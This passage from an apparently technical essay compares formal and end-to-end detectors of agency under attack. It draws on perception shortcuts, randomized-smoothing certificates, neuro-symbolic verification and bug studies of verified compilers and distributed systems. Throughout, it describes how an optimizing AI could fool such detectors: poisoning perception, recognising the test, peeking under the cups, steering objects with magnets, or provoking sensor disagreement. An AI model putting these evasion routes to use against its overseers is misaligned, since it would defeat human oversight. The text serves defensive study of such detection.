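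Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a shortcut in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They made 500 animations in which two shapes pursue goals in a simulated physical world, and they trained an end-to-end network, SocialGNN, to name each shape's goal and the relation between the shapes. When the shapes competed by pulling one object in opposite directions, SocialGNN never identified the relation correctly. It often classified the goals as shared, probably because the shapes moved together, as they would if cooperating.

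Ying and colleagues' own model, SIMPLE, got 91% of those relations right. It generates possible goals and strengths for both shapes, simulates the resulting paths, and favors the possibilities whose paths stay close to the observed ones. SIMPLE was given the path of every shape and object, which a detector connected to a camera would not have. Its score therefore shows what explicit reasoning can do when the variables are correct.

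Learned perception, φ, can take shortcuts too. It might locate the cheese by detecting the dish it usually lies on, which would be a reasoning shortcut of the kind Corallo and colleagues describe. But a developer can check a reported position with a ruler, and can photograph the cheese without the dish to see whether φ still finds it. There is no comparable way to check the label "agent", which is why people wanted a formal test.

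### Interventions in the physical world

With explicit variables, an experimenter knows what to change. Under the causal definition, she has to move the cheese and, separately, make the mouse's choice irrelevant to whether it gets any. A recording that only looks like a mouse no longer passes, because the reported movements have to change when she changes the experiment.

Randomness makes the responses harder to fake. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each of 20 blocks of rounds to decide which side the cheese will usually be on. A false signal that is independent of the coin has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 blocks.

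It is hard to keep the condition secret from the optimizer. The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example learns from earlier rounds, so it doesn't need to see the cheese before it runs. The experimenter can therefore hide the cheese under one of two identical cups and give φ only the part of the recording that shows the run. Then even a poisoned φ can't calculate the expected direction from the cheese's position. An AI that controls the box could still look under the cups, and an AI that drags fur with a magnet would still pass, because the fur does follow the cheese.

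A developer who screens trained networks for hidden agents can intervene more easily, by changing a simulated world and running the network again. But if the network can recognise the test, it is in the same position as an AI that can look under the cups.

An end-to-end classifier could also receive recordings of these experiments, but it would need labelled examples of agents and impostors under the same interventions, including rare impostors such as the toy with the magnetically steered rod. A formal layer is built to use the result of an intervention, whereas Treger and Ullman's 65% suggests that a network given that result as input won't necessarily learn to use it.

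### Simple instruments

Some variables can be measured without a neural network. A light beam on each side of the middle square can register which way the mouse leaves. Each beam is either broken or unbroken, so there is no image in which an optimizer could search for a misleading pattern, and a patch on the wall would have no effect.

To fake this reading without tampering with the sensor, an AI has to move something solid through the correct beam. To pass the whole test, it has to do so in a way that adapts to the cheese. So it needs something like the wheeled lump or the magnetic puppet, which exploit the definition or the choice of variables instead of perception. Such devices are usually harder to make than a patch, and someone who opens the box may find them.

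An instrument is trustworthy only if the optimizer can't control it or its connection to the detector. In Hallyburton and Pajic's work, a laser scanner measures distance directly and simple geometric rules turn the detected objects into relations such as "in front of", but the attacker deceives the scanner. Simple instruments also cover few variables. They can measure direction, weight or whether the food is gone, but not contentment. An inspector can read every number inside a trained network exactly, but has no simple instrument for inferring a goal from those numbers.

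Engineers could also feed the beam's signal into an end-to-end classifier, but it would be one input among thousands, and training might give it little weight. For example, the input that Zhou and colleagues added left most of the background bias in place. The designer of a formal detector can make its output depend on the beam alone. She also knows from the definition which readings are worth securing.

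### Agreement between models

A detector can run several perception models and give no verdict when they disagree. This doesn't help if one attack fools them all. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. Networks trained on similar data are especially likely to share weaknesses. In Philippon and Gagné's experiments, image classifiers that shared layers were much easier to fool than separate ones.

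Software testing gives a more hopeful example. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, by running randomly generated programs through several of them and comparing the results. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They suggest this is because most bugs occur in steps that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs often failed together. Combining a camera with a light beam is closer to using unrelated compilers than combining two networks trained on the same videos.

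Explicit variables make disagreements between sensors more informative. Hallyburton and Pajic turn each sensor's view into a list of relations, such as "the van is in front of the truck", and match the lists item by item. Their method can point to the object that an attacker has probably moved. They say that the comparison improves security if attackers can't consistently compromise all the sensors at once. Their paper is a feasibility study based on individual scenes, so it can't establish how often uncompromised sensors would disagree.

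Two end-to-end classifiers can also vote, but if one reports "agent" and the other "no agent", the developer can't tell from the verdicts what the classifiers disagree about. The classifiers might also agree for different and equally bad reasons. In either design, an optimizer whose only goal is to avoid detection may succeed by causing a disagreement, unless the developer treats every disagreement as a possible agent.

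Comparing several sets of variables has a similar limit. If all of them leave out the magnet under the floor, they can all lead to the same wrong conclusion that the fur is an agent.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular verdict. It covers attacks that nobody has tried, whereas other defences usually last only until someone finds a better attack.

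Randomized smoothing produces certificates by adding random noise to an input many times and taking the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer, p_B that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is no larger than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, R is about 0.32. By the same measure, turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white in a grey-scale image is an alteration of size √100 = 10, if black is 0 and white is 1. The certificate doesn't cover the patch on the wall.

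Zhang and colleagues also certified resistance to changes in meaning, by calculating how many concepts could be reversed without changing a smoothed classifier's answer. The classifier did not need explicit variables for this, because the concepts belonged to the generator, so the same method could be applied to a standard classifier. The standard classifier had the stronger certificate on some tasks, and the concept bottleneck did on others.

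Certificates can also cover a neural network and its formal layer together. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) converts logical rules into a network of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches it to the outputs of the neural networks. An existing verification program then calculates the range of values that each step of the combined network could produce if every pixel varied within the limit. These ranges are wider than necessary because exact ones would take too long to compute, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

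They tested it on images from a car's camera. One network detected red lights and cars in front, another chose whether to brake or accelerate, and the rules required braking in either case. The certificates became rare even for very small changes:

| Largest change to each pixel | Share of images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
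| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the last limit is about a thirtieth of 8/255, a common limit. The certificates guaranteed only that the outputs would continue to satisfy the rules, not that they would be correct. If an attack made one network miss a red light and the other accelerate, the outputs would still satisfy the rules.

Their other experiment suggests an advantage for explicit variables. The system added handwritten digits, and the researchers certified its sums against changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. Using exact calculations for the logical part, they certified 90.60% of sums of two digits and 78.31% of sums of five. A sum is secure only if all its digits are, and these rates are close to what we would expect if each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of being secure (0.952² ≈ 0.906 and 0.952⁵ ≈ 0.782).

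An agency test based on majorities doesn't need every reading to be certified. Suppose a device runs right in all 100 rounds of a condition, and φ reads them all correctly and has certificates for 95 of them. An attacker who stays within the certified limit can change at most five readings, so the majority remains "right". This is an inference from the digit results, and nobody has tried it on an agency test. An end-to-end classifier that maps the whole recording to one label has no separate readings to count, though it can use the same verification programs, which engineers designed for ordinary networks. It could vote on short clips, but a clip of one run doesn't show whether the animal or device adapts.

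### Low-level physical variables

One could try to avoid learned concepts by running the test on positions, speeds and forces. The detector would then no longer use a network to classify something as "running toward the cheese", so an optimizer would have less interpretation to exploit.

Ying and colleagues provide some evidence that detail matters by comparing SIMPLE with a version that reasoned only about coarse descriptions of the scene. The coarse version recognised when two shapes were acting independently, but identified their individual goals only 35% of the time in those scenes. SIMPLE's accuracy on goals did not differ significantly from people's in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth, competition, SIMPLE scored 59% and people scored 76%.

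This accuracy requires a lot of computing, since SIMPLE runs many physical simulations for every scene. The causal test would require far more. The mouse model has 30 ordered pairs of variables to check. With 100 low-level variables and a mechanism for each, there would be 200 × 199 = 39,800 pairs. For each pair, the experimenter may need to try every setting of the other 198 variables. If each had just two values, that would be 2¹⁹⁸ settings, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

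Someone also still has to group the small parts into larger things. SIMPLE received shapes that were already separated and identified as agents, objects or landmarks. A list of particle positions doesn't contain an item called "cheese", so a test that specifies the mouse's goal must eventually use a coarser variable. Even if a fixed rule does the grouping instead of a neural network, the grouping remains open to the attacks on boundaries and frames.

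An end-to-end classifier can take low-level measurements as input too. It then learns its own coarse description, which nobody can inspect as easily.

| Safeguard | Main limit | Can an end-to-end classifier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interventions | The optimizer may be able to tell which experiment is running | Yes, but training must teach it to use the results |
| Simple instruments | They measure few variables, and someone must protect them | Yes, as extra inputs that it may ignore |
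| Agreement between models | One attack may fool several models | Yes, but only by comparing verdicts |
| Certificates | They cover only changes within a limit | Yes, but without certificates for separate readings |
| Low-level variables | Cost, and the need to group small parts | Yes, but it learns the grouping itself |

### Lessons from verified software

Some programs, like a formal detector, combine one part that has been proved correct with other parts that have not. Two studies looked for errors in such programs and recorded where each error occurred.

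Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers and reported more than 325 bugs to their developers. One compiler was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Six of the bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code were in the front end, an unproved part that first processes the program. Two more arose because the formal description of the target machine left out a limit on the size of a number. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the resulting errors. They also found a handful of crashes.

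In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, although they had found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

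| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Tools that build or check the proofs | 3 |
| Specifications, which state what the system should do | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. Of 555 sampled bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes.

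The proofs therefore seem to have worked where they applied, and most of the remaining errors were where the proved part met the rest of the system. The shim layer resembles φ, and a specification resembles the definition of agency together with its variables. A specification bug can easily make a test empty. One check was meant to confirm that a photograph had arrived, but it tested a condition that was already true, so it could never fail.

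Knowing where errors cluster also made the systems easier to test. The parts at the boundary typically contained only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that focused on these parts and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The developer of a formal detector can similarly focus testing on φ and its connection to T.

The comparison with software is too favourable to the formal detector in three ways. First, the proved part of CompCert performs a difficult task in which other compilers make many mistakes. A detector's formal layer may only compare four readings, with the difficult task left to φ, so a proof about T rules out a smaller share of the likely errors.

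Second, engineers can specify what a shim layer should do. One of the 11 bugs occurred because the code assumed that a whole network message would arrive in one piece, and a programmer can correct that assumption exactly. Nobody has an exact specification of which images contain a mouse, so the proof can't be extended to φ in the way that CompCert's developer extended the compiler's proof to part of the front end.

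The third difference is who was looking for the errors. Yang and colleagues used random programs, and Fonseca and colleagues combined testing with reading the code. Neither study involved an optimizer that could act on the world and gain from a wrong result. A bug that affects one input in a billion may never matter to an ordinary user, but an optimizer can make that input occur every time. One of the shim-layer bugs could be exploited this way, because it let a client hide an extra command inside an ordinary request. We can therefore use the counts to judge where errors are likely to be, but not how much protection remains once something exploits them.

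### Is the advantage erased, reduced or reversed?

No published experiment compares the two designs as detectors of agency under attack, so all three possible answers rely on evidence from related systems.

One could argue that explicit variables lose their advantage because an optimizer that controls φ can obtain either verdict, and most of the safeguards also work to some extent for an end-to-end classifier. Chen and Zhao come closest to this position when they attribute the robustness of their circuits entirely to the networks that recognise attributes. The argument is strong if every variable comes from a perception model that the optimizer can manipulate, but weaker if some come from a light beam or the experimenter's own record. It also concerns only deliberate attacks, and a formal layer may still avoid ordinary mistakes, such as classifying a toy as an agent because it has a face.

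Corallo and colleagues report that a logic program made the systems they tested more robust on average, but not against every target. Hallyburton and Pajic are more optimistic, and conclude that perception needs explicit relations between objects. They argue that hardening a neural network can't stop attacks that change the meaning of a scene. For example, a network trained to recognise a car anywhere will also recognise one whose laser readings an attacker has shifted, so averaging over many samples of the readings doesn't help.

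The best argument that explicit variables offer a real but limited advantage is that a definition of agency identifies the few variables that determine the verdict. A developer can then protect those variables. In a test of whether a box contains a mouse, for instance, the developer can hide the cheese under a cup and measure the mouse's direction with a beam. An optimizer that could have fooled a classifier by putting a patch on an empty box now has to build a device that responds to the experiment. This argument applies best to a physical box with a few measurable variables, and much less well to a search for hidden goals inside a neural network, where every important variable may depend on a learned interpretation.

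The third position is that the formal design is worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute a version of it to Sinha and colleagues, whose attacks on concept bottlenecks suggested that an explicit layer of concepts gives attackers an additional target. Corallo and colleagues cite a similar argument by Parmar, who lists possible points of attack in a system's perception, knowledge, reasoning, coordination and data. An attacker who can read the definition also knows which readings to falsify. With an end-to-end classifier, he would have to search for a weakness, although standard attacks often find one quickly. Zhang and colleagues' own results are too mixed to show that explicit concepts are worse in general.

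A formal design could also be worse because people trust it too much. Corallo and colleagues note that people assume such a design is robust. A proof about T may lead developers to test φ less thoroughly, or to act on a verdict they would otherwise have questioned. No study cited here measures this effect, but one of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues report shows how it could happen. When the program that checked the proofs crashed, another tool reported that the software had passed, even if the software was wrong. The tool gave no visible warning, and the process took about as long as usual.

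Fonseca and colleagues' remedy was to give the tools examples that should fail and check that they did. The equivalent for an agency detector would be to occasionally put a clockwork toy in the box without telling the system that benefits from the verdict.
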